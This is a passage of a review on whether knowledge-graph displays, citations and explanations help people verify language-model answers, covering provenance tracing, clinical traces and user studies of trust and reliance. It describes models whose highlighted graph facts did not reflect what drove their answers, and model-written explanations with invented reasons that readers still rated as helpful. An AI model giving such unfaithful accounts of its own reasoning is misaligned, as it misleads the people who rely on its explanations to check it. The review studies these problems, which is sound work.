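Each stored statement gets a symbol. Multiplying symbols means that the result needed all of those statements together, and adding terms means that any one of them would have been enough. For the question of who is interested in a work by Leonardo, suppose the database holds three statements:

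- x₁: the Mona Lisa | was created by | Leonardo da Vinci
- x₂: Bob | is interested in | the Mona Lisa, from Bob's profile
- x₃: Bob | is interested in | the Mona Lisa, from a newspaper interview

The answer "Bob" follows from x₁ and x₂, or from x₁ and x₃, so its provenance is:

x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ = x₁·(x₂ + x₃)

Replacing a statement's symbol with 0 shows what happens to the answer if that statement is false. If the profile is wrong, x₂ becomes 0 and x₁·x₃ remains, so the answer still has support. If Leonardo didn't paint the Mona Lisa, x₁ becomes 0 and so does the whole expression, so the answer has no support. Replacing every symbol with 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive the answer. A plain drawing would show the three facts without making it obvious that both derivations depend on x₁.

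In general, the polynomial has one term for each derivation, and each term is the product of the facts used in that derivation (*PAGR*, 2026). This basic form covers only queries without negation. The answer to "Who is *not* interested in Leonardo?", for example, would depend on the absence of a fact, and an absent fact has no symbol.

### What 400 traces revealed

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) applies this method to graphs that a language model has extracted from text. The system, released in October 2026, traces each answer back to the exact words it came from.

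The model reads a passage, writes triples and quotes the words that support each part of a triple. An ordinary program then searches the passage for those quotations and returns any it can't find to the model for correction. When two passages yield the same triple, the system keeps both copies, like x₂ and x₃ above. To answer a question, the model writes a SPARQL query, and the database returns the result with its polynomial. The final answer can't depart from the query results because no language model writes it.

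For a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*, the result is "Lebanese" and the provenance is a product of two statements, one naming the director and one giving his nationality. The second comes from a sentence that calls him "a Lebanese film director" but doesn't contain the word "nationality", so even this correct triple involved some interpretation by the model.

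El Amrani and Galárraga tried the system on 400 questions, 200 each from two standard collections, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The queries ran in 398 cases and returned an answer in 327. The system could trace every statement in the polynomial to its source in 311 cases, 193 from 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 118 from MuSiQue.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The model had the expected answer and the supporting reasoning when it built the graph and wrote the query, and the graph contained only passages relevant to the question. El Amrani and Galárraga point out that the results don't show how the system would perform on new questions. They don't report how many of the 327 answers were right.

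The individual cases are more informative. In one, the system was asked which country the director of *Meesaya Murukku* came from. It correctly answered India, and its trace accurately located the word "Indian" in the source. But the source used that word to describe the film, not the director, so the claim lacked support.

Another question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed. The system correctly answered 1986, the year Acornsoft closed. The text supported both statements it used, but nothing in the query established that Acornsoft had published the game. The model may have got this right only because it knew the expected answer in advance. A reader who checked each statement separately would not have found the missing connection.

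Both answers were right, so an accuracy score would have missed these errors, as *TRIAGE* warns. The errors would matter if someone reused the faulty triple or asked about a director from a different country than the film.

Provenance doesn't help when the query returns no answer. In one case, the question was when the father of a man named Aldobrandino was born. The graph contained both the relation to the father and his date of birth, but the model had created two identifiers for the father and attached one fact to each, so the query couldn't join them and returned nothing. Finding the fault required searching the graph and the query by hand. A reader could easily have concluded that the date was unknown, much as one LinkQ participant did about flaws in Chrome.

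These cases show that a complete trace can lead an attentive reader to an error. El Amrani and Galárraga chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such faults are. The study didn't test whether ordinary readers would follow such a trace.

### Complete traces and correct medicine

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) test traces on a much larger scale in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*. Their engine turns the results of a medical knowledge-graph program into reports that give the facts about each patient, the rules that applied, and any recommended tests or care. Fixed rules produce every report without a language model, so the comparison with GraphRAG is limited.

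The team examined data on 11,289 patients. The program had assessed each patient for dengue, malaria and influenza, which gave 33,867 traces, and every trace contained a list of facts and a report. The team also made five altered copies of each of 90 traces, with one fault per copy, such as a false statement about the patient, a rule that didn't exist or a test that wasn't on the approved list. A checking program caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 originals.

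Das and colleagues state that this doesn't establish clinical correctness. Their checks cover whether the parts of a trace are present and consistent, but not whether the rules express medical knowledge correctly or whether patients would benefit. The planted faults were all ones that a program can find by comparing the trace with the engine's own data and rules. None was a bad medical rule that the engine had applied and recorded correctly. The traces, which they call "partial execution records", also omit some details because certain steps list at most eight findings.

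In another experiment, they introduced a small error into the engine's input, so that partly recorded evidence counted as missing. This changed the recommendations in 20 of the 90 traces. In ten dengue cases, the engine no longer flagged thickened blood as a warning sign and recommended fluids and rest instead of urgent review. A report based on the altered evidence could still present its facts, rule and conclusion in a logical order.

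### How to test whether a display is faithful

What a visible graph can guarantee depends on how the system made it. If a database computed the answer and recorded its provenance, the graph can guarantee that the answer follows from specific stored statements under a specific query. The reader still has to judge whether the statements are true, whether the query matches the question and whether the database lacks something important. If a language model wrote the answer, a graph of the retrieved facts can guarantee only that those facts were in the prompt. An outside check guarantees even less about the answer's origin, because it shows only whether a program found something similar in another source.

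For answers written by a model, several tools try to measure which facts mattered. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes nodes, links or paths from the graph and looks at how the answer changes. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, do the same with single nodes and links and turn the result into a score:

importance of a fact = 1 − similarity between the original answer and the answer without that fact

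XGRAG then divides every score by the highest one for that question, so the top-ranked fact scores 1 even if removing it barely changed the answer. A display based on these scores could highlight such a fact.

Removing one fact at a time can also miss facts that support the answer. If the provenance polynomial is x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃, deleting either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear unimportant, but deleting them together removes the answer's support. A model that remembers the fact from training creates the same problem, because its memory acts as another derivation that nobody can delete.

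The evaluation of XGRAG doesn't resolve this. The researchers decided which facts should have scored highly by measuring how similar each one was to the wording of the answer. A method can therefore score well by picking facts that resemble the answer, whether or not the model used them.

A better test would replace facts instead of only removing them:

1. Change a displayed fact so that a different, specific answer should follow, and count how often the model gives it.
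2. Change facts that the display leaves out, and check that the answer stays the same.
3. Repeat the question without any changes, to measure how much the answer varies by chance.
4. Include both facts that the model is likely to know and facts that it can't know.

A model has no stored knowledge of an invented drug, so it has to rely on the graph. A test that used only invented drugs would therefore make almost any display look faithful, including one that fails on ordinary questions. With well-known facts, faithfulness can also conflict with safety. A model that rejects a false statement about corticosteroids in the graph protects the patient, but the graph beside its answer no longer shows where the answer came from. The system could report the disagreement instead of displaying the rejected statement as support.

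An older study gives reason to take such tests seriously. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) worked with earlier models that highlighted the graph facts they supposedly relied on. When the researchers greatly changed the graphs' structure and meaning, the models performed about as well as before.

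## Do people find more errors with a graph than with text or cited sources?

Even a faithful graph helps readers check an answer only if they can use it to find errors. Designers could instead show a written explanation or cite the documents behind the answer, both of which take less work. To justify the extra work, a graph should help people catch more wrong answers than these alternatives do, without making them reject more right ones.

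An experiment on school mathematics seems to show that people can find more errors with a graph than with text, but it tested a reasoning graph, whose nodes are quantities in a calculation, rather than a graph of stored facts.

### Checking worked mathematics in four formats

For *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou and colleagues asked 129 undergraduates at two American universities to check solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics. They dropped four students who worked implausibly fast or slowly, leaving 125. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats:

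- Plain text gave the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text showed the same steps one at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back.
- Interactive code turned each step into a line of a simple program, which the student could run line by line.
- The interactive graph drew quantities as nodes and calculations as links, from left to right, with some text underneath.

One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A graph would connect the tile size and the two counts to a width of 5 feet and a length of 10 feet, and connect those to an area of 50 square feet. If a solution treated the width of 60 inches as 60 feet, a student could trace the implausibly large area back to the width node.

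One of the ten solutions was correct. The other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or an invented fact. Students judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it wasn't, typed which step was wrong.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
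| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. Students with the graph were also the fastest on average, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

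### Suspicion and real checking

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked them all wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average of every group, including the one with the graph. A format that only made students more suspicious would also have raised the share of correct judgments, so that share can't show whether students checked carefully. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set covering all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people.

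Being suspicious of a solution doesn't help a student locate the faulty step, and a random guess among the four to seven steps would be right between 14% and 25% of the time. The graph's 19-point lead over plain text in locating errors is therefore much better evidence that it helped. If the percentages are out of all nine faulty solutions, students with the graph located about 7.7 errors on average and students with plain text about 5.9.

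Neither measure is very informative about under-trust, because each student saw only one correct solution, so a group of about 30 made only about 30 judgments on correct work. This gap is serious because the graph in Wang and colleagues' experiment made people reject more right answers on visual puzzles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that interactive formats lead to more appropriate reliance, but that includes accepting good answers, which their experiment could hardly test.

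The students also had advantages that most readers of a graph lack. They were checking school arithmetic they could have done themselves, and each problem contained all the information they needed. People who find error after error may stay more alert than people who use a system that is usually right.

### Mistakes in the reported statistics

Zhou and colleagues compared the four formats with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and checks whether the groups' ranks differ more than chance would explain. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the share of solutions judged correctly, locating the faulty step, and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The result is especially hard to believe for time, because the group averages were within seven seconds of each other and individual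 times had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds.

The paper also gives an impossible figure, 300.8, for the statistic U in one of its follow-up tests on locating errors. U counts the pairs of people in which a member of one group did better than a member of the other, with a tie counting as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5.

These look like copying or typing mistakes. The comparisons between the graph and plain text have their own results (p = 0.003 for judging solutions and p < 0.001 for locating errors), so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated figure. Anyone relying on the exact numbers should still recalculate them from the data first.

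### The graph or the controls?

The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in the share of solutions judged correctly. Interactive text, which has no graph, raised the location score by 13.2 points, compared with 19.1 for the graph, so about 70% of the improvement did not require a graph. The other six points might come from the graph or from chance, and with about 30 students in each group, the experiment was too small to determine which.

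All three interactive formats kept the problem on screen beside the solution, with a short summary of the important quantities below the problem, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Plain text lacked these features. If a solution used 12 tiles instead of 10, a student could catch the mistake by comparing the solution with the summary, whether the solution was a graph, a program or a paragraph. To isolate the effect of the graph, the researchers would have needed to test a static graph without these aids, or plain text with them.

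Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine kinds of error. Each student saw each kind only once, so the tests could have detected only very large differences. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a graph exposes, say, a missing step better than a wrong number.

Students' opinions were also mixed. They rated the graph highest for understanding a solution and for spotting errors, but they found the code more engaging and would most like to use interactive text to study mathematics.

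### An older comparison of graphs and text

In the book recommendation study by Delarue and colleagues, people preferred a graph but scored higher on understanding with a short text. The researchers measured understanding by how strongly people agreed with statements about why the system had chosen the book. We can learn little from this about finding errors, because no recommendation was right or wrong and nobody had to check one.

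The graph scored lower even though the researchers had redesigned it after interviews. An earlier version linked readers to the books they had read, but interviewees asked for more information about the books themselves. The new version was a network of books, with colours for features such as genre and author. Overall usability ratings didn't differ significantly between the new graph and the text, although people with the most expertise found the text more usable.

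### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

Citations are probably the simplest alternative to a graph. Readers can open them to check an answer, but citations might also reassure people who never open them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust among 303 people from an online research panel. Each person typed in ten questions of their own and received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people received links from a web search for the answer, while others received random links that belonged to earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

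Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came from the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence is weak. In their statistical model, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citation, and a random one raised it by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13 points. They didn't test whether that increase was larger than chance would produce. It probably wasn't, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than two points and the random group contained fewer than 90 people.

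The experiment included random citations that people had checked. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below answers with no citation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that relevant citations raise stated trust a little, but it does not establish whether irrelevant ones raise it at all.

### Does checking a citation lower trust?

In this experiment, checking an answer meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

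Ding and colleagues had predicted this. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, they hold that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so low trust should lead people to check. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so the people who did may have been suspicious already. The "significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations" described in the paper's abstract therefore may not mean that checking lowered trust.

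Another of their results fits that explanation. They expected people who discovered a random citation to trust the following answers less, but found no significant change. Perhaps seeing a web address doesn't affect people's trust much because they would have to open the page to learn whether it supports the answer.

The researchers also didn't record which of ChatGPT's answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether people's higher trust in answers with relevant citations was justified, or whether citations help people find errors.

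### Sources when the answer is wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested citations on answers they knew to be right or wrong. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (The true share is about 48%.) A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

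The last column of the table combines the other two, giving the share of people's final answers that were correct.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

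The explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what advocates hope a graph will do.

People accepted wrong answers very often throughout, partly because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones, and people accepted more of the wrong ones even when they had only the answer to judge by.

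Whether sources work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the system is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, adding the explanation would help more than it hurt once the system was right more than about 57% of the time.

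### How many people open the sources

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link to a source, whereas half of the 14 practitioners in the LinkQ study followed links to check answers.

Participants rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they clicked a link, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they clicked. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks, since Kim and colleagues let participants choose.

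People who opened at least one source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. A link leads to a whole page, where the reader has to find the relevant fact and notice that it conflicts with the answer.

### Contradictions in plain sight

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this. People accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

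These contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three of Kim and colleagues' questions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Even so, most people accepted a conclusion that the numbers in the same paragraph ruled out.

Without adding any facts, a graph or two-row table that placed the populations next to each other might help more people notice that one is half of the other. The closest test of this is in the mathematics experiment, where one of the nine planted errors was a step that contradicted another. The graph produced no significant improvement on that error, though the test was weak.

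### Linking each claim to its evidence

A more detailed kind of citation could save readers from searching a whole document. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a tool that divides both an answer and its sources into separate claims. This resembles the way a knowledge graph divides text into triples, but PaperTrail displays the claims as a list of cards, not as a graph. It works in four steps:

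1. A language model extracts the claims from each source paper in advance, and a program finds the sentences that might support them.
2. When someone asks a question, the model writes an answer and then splits it into claims.
3. The model matches the claims in the answer to claims in the papers.
4. The interface shows the matched claims in teal, with their evidence, and marks relevant claims that the answer left out in red.

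The red cards can reveal omissions. An ordinary citation can't do this, because it points only to material that the answer used.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. The participants edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other, in a random order designed so that half would start with each. The ordinary citations were fairly good, since clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the exact passage from the paper.

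| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No (p = 0.313) |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes (p = 0.026) |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail that correlation was close to zero.

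Reliance here has a narrower meaning than in the other experiments:

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The calculation leaves out minor words such as "the", so a score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance, whether the draft was right or wrong. Someone who corrected a serious error by changing one number would score almost the same as someone who missed it. The study therefore shows that people didn't rewrite more with PaperTrail, but not whether they found more errors.

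The conditions also discouraged careful checking. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the tool took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". With a faster tool and a paper of their own to defend, they might have acted on their doubts.

### Which explanations produced false trust

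The experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people judged a language model's answers to difficult exam problems, adds another way to count mistakes. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Over-trust, by contrast, is the share of all wrong answers that a person accepts. Someone who accepts all 15 of a system's answers, 5 of which are wrong, has an over-trust of 100% but a false trust of 33%.

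| What participants saw | False trust |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 43.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% |

By Palod and colleagues' own definition and figures, every kind of explanation produced less false trust than no explanation. Yet they write that reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the answer-only group had the highest false trust and suggest that its members knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

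The one-sided argument led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. Explanations had the same effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8% but false trust fell from about 54% to 51%. Anyone who claims that explanations mislead people should therefore say which measure they are using.

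The one-sided argument barely reduced false trust among people who couldn't solve a problem themselves, the group that most needs help. Their false trust was 54.3% with the answer alone and 53.6% with the argument. It was 45.9% with arguments on both sides and 43.9% with the model's full reasoning, though these subgroups are small and the differences between them uncertain. People were most likely to call the one-sided argument helpful, in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning.

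All of these explanations were text. Like the one-sided argument, a knowledge graph that shows only the path to an answer includes facts in favour of that answer and none against it. Finding out whether it has the same effect would require a separate experiment.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies showed people the same answers with a knowledge graph, a table and cited passages. Zhou and colleagues compared a graph with text but offered no sources. Kim and colleagues tested sources without a graph, and both interfaces in the PaperTrail study used text. Their percentages aren't comparable either, because the tasks, the readers and the share of wrong answers differed.

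A fair comparison would need several things:

- Every format should contain the same facts. For the claim that oat bran helps with high cholesterol, the graph would draw two links, the table would list the same two triples in rows, and the citations would show the sentences they came from. Those sentences may contain details that the triples leave out, such as the dose, so people with the graph or table should be able to open them too.
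- Every format should have the same controls. If people can click through the graph one link at a time, they should be able to go through the table one row at a time. Otherwise the result could again be due to interactivity.
- One group should see only the answer, to show whether any of the formats is better than nothing.
- The wrong answers should be wrong for different reasons. When the triple "pineapple contains ozone" is false, the graph and the table both repeat the mistake, and only the passage about pineapple "treated with ozone" exposes it. A graph might do better when the facts are true but don't connect. An experiment with only one kind of error could favour one format from the start.
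- Researchers should record people's answers before and after they see the display, which fault they identify, how many right answers they reject, whether they open the sources and how long they take.

The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers when shown citations and 40% when shown a graph. Researchers would need about 385 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person judged four wrong answers, each group would need nearly 100 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be similar. Palod and colleagues had about a quarter as many.

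A realistic error rate would give each person many more answers to check. If the system were wrong once in ten answers, each person would have to check 40 answers to see four wrong ones.

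## Do ratings of trust show that people rely on the right answers?

Counting how many wrong answers people accept requires many participants and a set of answers known to be right or wrong. A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes, so developers of graph displays often use ratings or opinions instead. KnowNet's developers relied on experts' comments. *Context-KG* (2026), which introduces a tool for drawing knowledge graphs, asked 15 people to assess the tool's drawings and judge how trustworthy its generated insights were. TRACE's evaluation is an exception, since it counted the errors that its 12 participants missed.

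Research on trust in artificial agents generally also often relies on self-reports alone. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of agents that look or act somewhat human, and finds 46 that used only self-reports and seven that also observed what people did. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports that many experimenters heavily alter tested questionnaires, so two studies that both report a gain in "trust" may have measured different things.

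### What a rating can prove

| What people rate | What a higher score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | They feel more confident in it | Whether the extra confidence went to right answers |
| Usability | They find it easy to use | Whether they check its answers |
| Which of two explanations is better | They prefer one | Whether either helps them judge an answer |
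| Whether they could spot an error | They expect to notice errors | Whether they do notice them |

Ratings may partly reflect behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. But the paper also gives a negative correlation within each of its three conditions, which would be odd unless the conditions differed greatly. And someone who follows the advice more often may just be accepting more wrong answers.

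How much people trust a source can also differ from how much they rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because it was socially easier to ask. The PaperTrail study found lower trust but no change in reliance.

A rating would say more about calibration if researchers asked for one after every answer and separated the right answers from the wrong ones:

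trust gap = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers

An interface that raises trust in every answer by one point leaves this gap unchanged. TRACE's participants rated usefulness rather than trust, but the same subtraction applied to their ratings gives a gap of only 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

### High ratings for invented reasons

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an explanation would help them notice mistakes. Their system recommends films by following paths through a knowledge graph, for example from a film someone has watched to its genre and then to another film in that genre. A language model then explained each recommendation. Some prompts gave the model the path. Others gave it neither the path nor the films the user had watched, so it had to invent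 its reasons.

The team had 216 people rate explanations from five versions of the prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations based only on the path had the lowest average, 3.12. The highest average, 3.63, was for explanations from a prompt that left out both the path and the viewing history and described the user only as someone who occasionally watched films and didn't know how the system worked. Across all five versions, people agreed most with the statement that the explanation "would help me to identify when the recommendations are wrong", which averaged 3.78.

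The path explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, so people may have liked the detail rather than the invention. Nobody saw a drawing of the graph. Still, the ratings didn't separate explanations based on the system's actual path from ones a model made up.

### A language model in the patient's place

*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large gain in trust from a knowledge graph. The system asks about a patient's symptoms and suggests a syndrome, the kind of diagnosis used in traditional Chinese medicine. It draws a graph linking the symptoms to possible syndromes and updates it after each reply. The paper reports a Cohen's d of 1.82 for "diagnostic trust" over 30 cases. Cohen's d is the average difference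 divided by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Instead of using real patients, the study had Gemini 3 Flash simulate the patient for up to five rounds of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored each consultation from the patient's point of view on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Score | With the graph | Without it | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2.87 | 2.17 | 1.35 |
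| Traceable evidence | 3.37 | 2.40 | 1.73 |
| Confidence in the reasoning | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Complete information | 3.40 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| Trust | 2.70 | 2.10 | 1.27 |
| Average of the five | 2.97 | 2.22 | 1.82 |

The d of 1.82 is for the average of all five scores. For trust alone, d was 1.27, and the trust score with the graph was still below the midpoint of the scale.

Even a d of 1.27 makes the gain look larger than it is, because the model's scores varied so little. A gain of 0.60 points gives that d only if the standard deviation is about 0.47. When Wardatzky and colleagues had people rate the path explanations, the standard deviation between raters was about 1.26. With that standard deviation, the same gain would give a d of about 0.5.

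The scores also don't measure whether the trust was deserved. In a separate test on more than 2,000 patient records, the system's first choice of syndrome was right 47% of the time, far more often than the two language models it was compared with. Even so, a well-calibrated patient should have doubted more than half of such diagnoses. The paper doesn't separate the trust scores for right and wrong diagnoses. It also describes the rated results as generated with and without the graph, so their content may have differed as well as their display.

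Wang, Wang and colleagues did no human experiments, according to their ethics statement, and they acknowledge that they still need a study with practitioners. Yet they write that the graph "substantially enhanced users' perception" of how complete the information was.

### Can simulated readers replace real ones?

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with 50 people from an earlier experiment who had seen the opening of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the opening sounded certain, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. The most accurate model did so only 33% to 53% of the time.

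Across all subjects and levels of certainty, that model was wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It misjudged the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

Positive results from models can also be misleading. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The two figures may come from different models, but a model with both rates would produce a significant effect about as often when people showed no significant effect as when they showed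 one.

Calibration is especially hard to simulate because a good graph affects trust in right and wrong answers differently, which statisticians call an interaction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions.

Hullman and colleagues think simulations can help researchers choose which designs to test on people and, after statistical correction, add precision to a human study. The diagnostic system's scores could help with choosing designs.

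### Two clinicians and an untrained model

Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, asked only two people. The team trained small language models to predict from hospital records whether a patient would have a particular disease at the next visit, and to explain why. To make the training examples, they gave a larger model the true outcome and paths from the medical graph PrimeKG, and had it write out the reasoning. They kept only the examples that reached the right conclusion.

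A professor of medicine reviewed 65 cases and a student in a combined medical and research degree reviewed 50. For each case they saw the patient's details, the true outcome and two unlabelled explanations, one from the trained model and one from the same model before this training. They preferred the trained model's explanation for clarity in 96.5% of the 115 cases, for its choice of evidence in 94.8% and for medical correctness in 98.3%.

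These overwhelming preferences can't be credited to the graph, because training on 1,000 visits had raised the model's accuracy from 47.1% to 85.4%. The clinicians knew the true outcome, so they could often see that the untrained model was wrong, and one of their criteria was whether the reasoning fitted the outcome.

The team had also trained a version without the graph, which would have made a fairer comparison. Its accuracy was 86.1%, slightly higher than with the graph, although the graph improved how well the model ranked patients by risk. If the clinicians had compared these two trained versions, their preferences would have provided some evidence of what the graph contributed to the explanations.

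The paper also doesn't report how far the clinicians agreed with each other. According to the paper, both rated 55 of the cases and the team calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, but only symbols appear where the three values should be. The omission matters because two people who independently prefer the same model 95% of the time will agree by chance in about 90% of cases.

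The clinicians read text without a graph on screen and did not have to decide whether to accept a prediction. So the study is evidence about the quality of a trained model's writing and reasoning, not about a display or trust.

### Five physicians look for the evidence

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five physicians test the system described in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*. Each physician used it for 10 to 15 minutes, asking their own questions and trying to find the supporting passages in a collection of the original papers. The system scored 96.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire.

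Four physicians said they had found both the right paper and the right passage, and the fifth reported finding only the paper. Nobody checked these reports. All five gave the system the top score for ease of locating evidence, including the physician who had not found the passage. Ratings for ease of verifying evidence were slightly lower, at 4.6 out of 5.

In a separate test, three experts graded answers to 80 questions from 0 to 5 for accuracy. The system averaged 3.05, compared with 2.02 for the same language model without the graph. Accuracy improved, but the system's accuracy score was much less impressive than its usability score. The experts found no unsupported statements in 78 of the system's 80 answers, and found some in 11 of the plain model's. An answer can evidently be fully sourced and still leave out or get wrong what the question asked for.

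The usability test, which Li, Zhao and colleagues call exploratory, had no comparison group and measured neither trust nor reliance. Their example screen shows a written answer with source identifiers, so the scores don't isolate the effect of showing a graph.

### Choosing the more trustworthy answer

In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog come closer to testing whether people trust better answers more. They showed people two answers to the same question, one designed to be better, and asked which they trusted more. The better answers drew on relevant documents, while the worse ones came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. People then judged the same pair again with explanations added.

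People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%) without explanations and in 165 (55%) with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one.

The improvement is large, but the explanations came close to revealing which answer was better. An explanation might describe the worse answer as having "no traceable origin" or as probably missing important points. Even so, people preferred the worse answer or trusted both equally in 45% of comparisons. Some liked the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others said that sources didn't matter for a subjective question, such as which Marvel film is best.

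Every explanation in the study was truthful, so the experiment can't show what happens when an explanation is wrong, as when KnowNet marked the claim about procaine as supported. The sample was also small. Only 21 people made the 300 comparisons, and the six who completed every set of questions made 180 of those comparisons.

### An experiment that could settle the question

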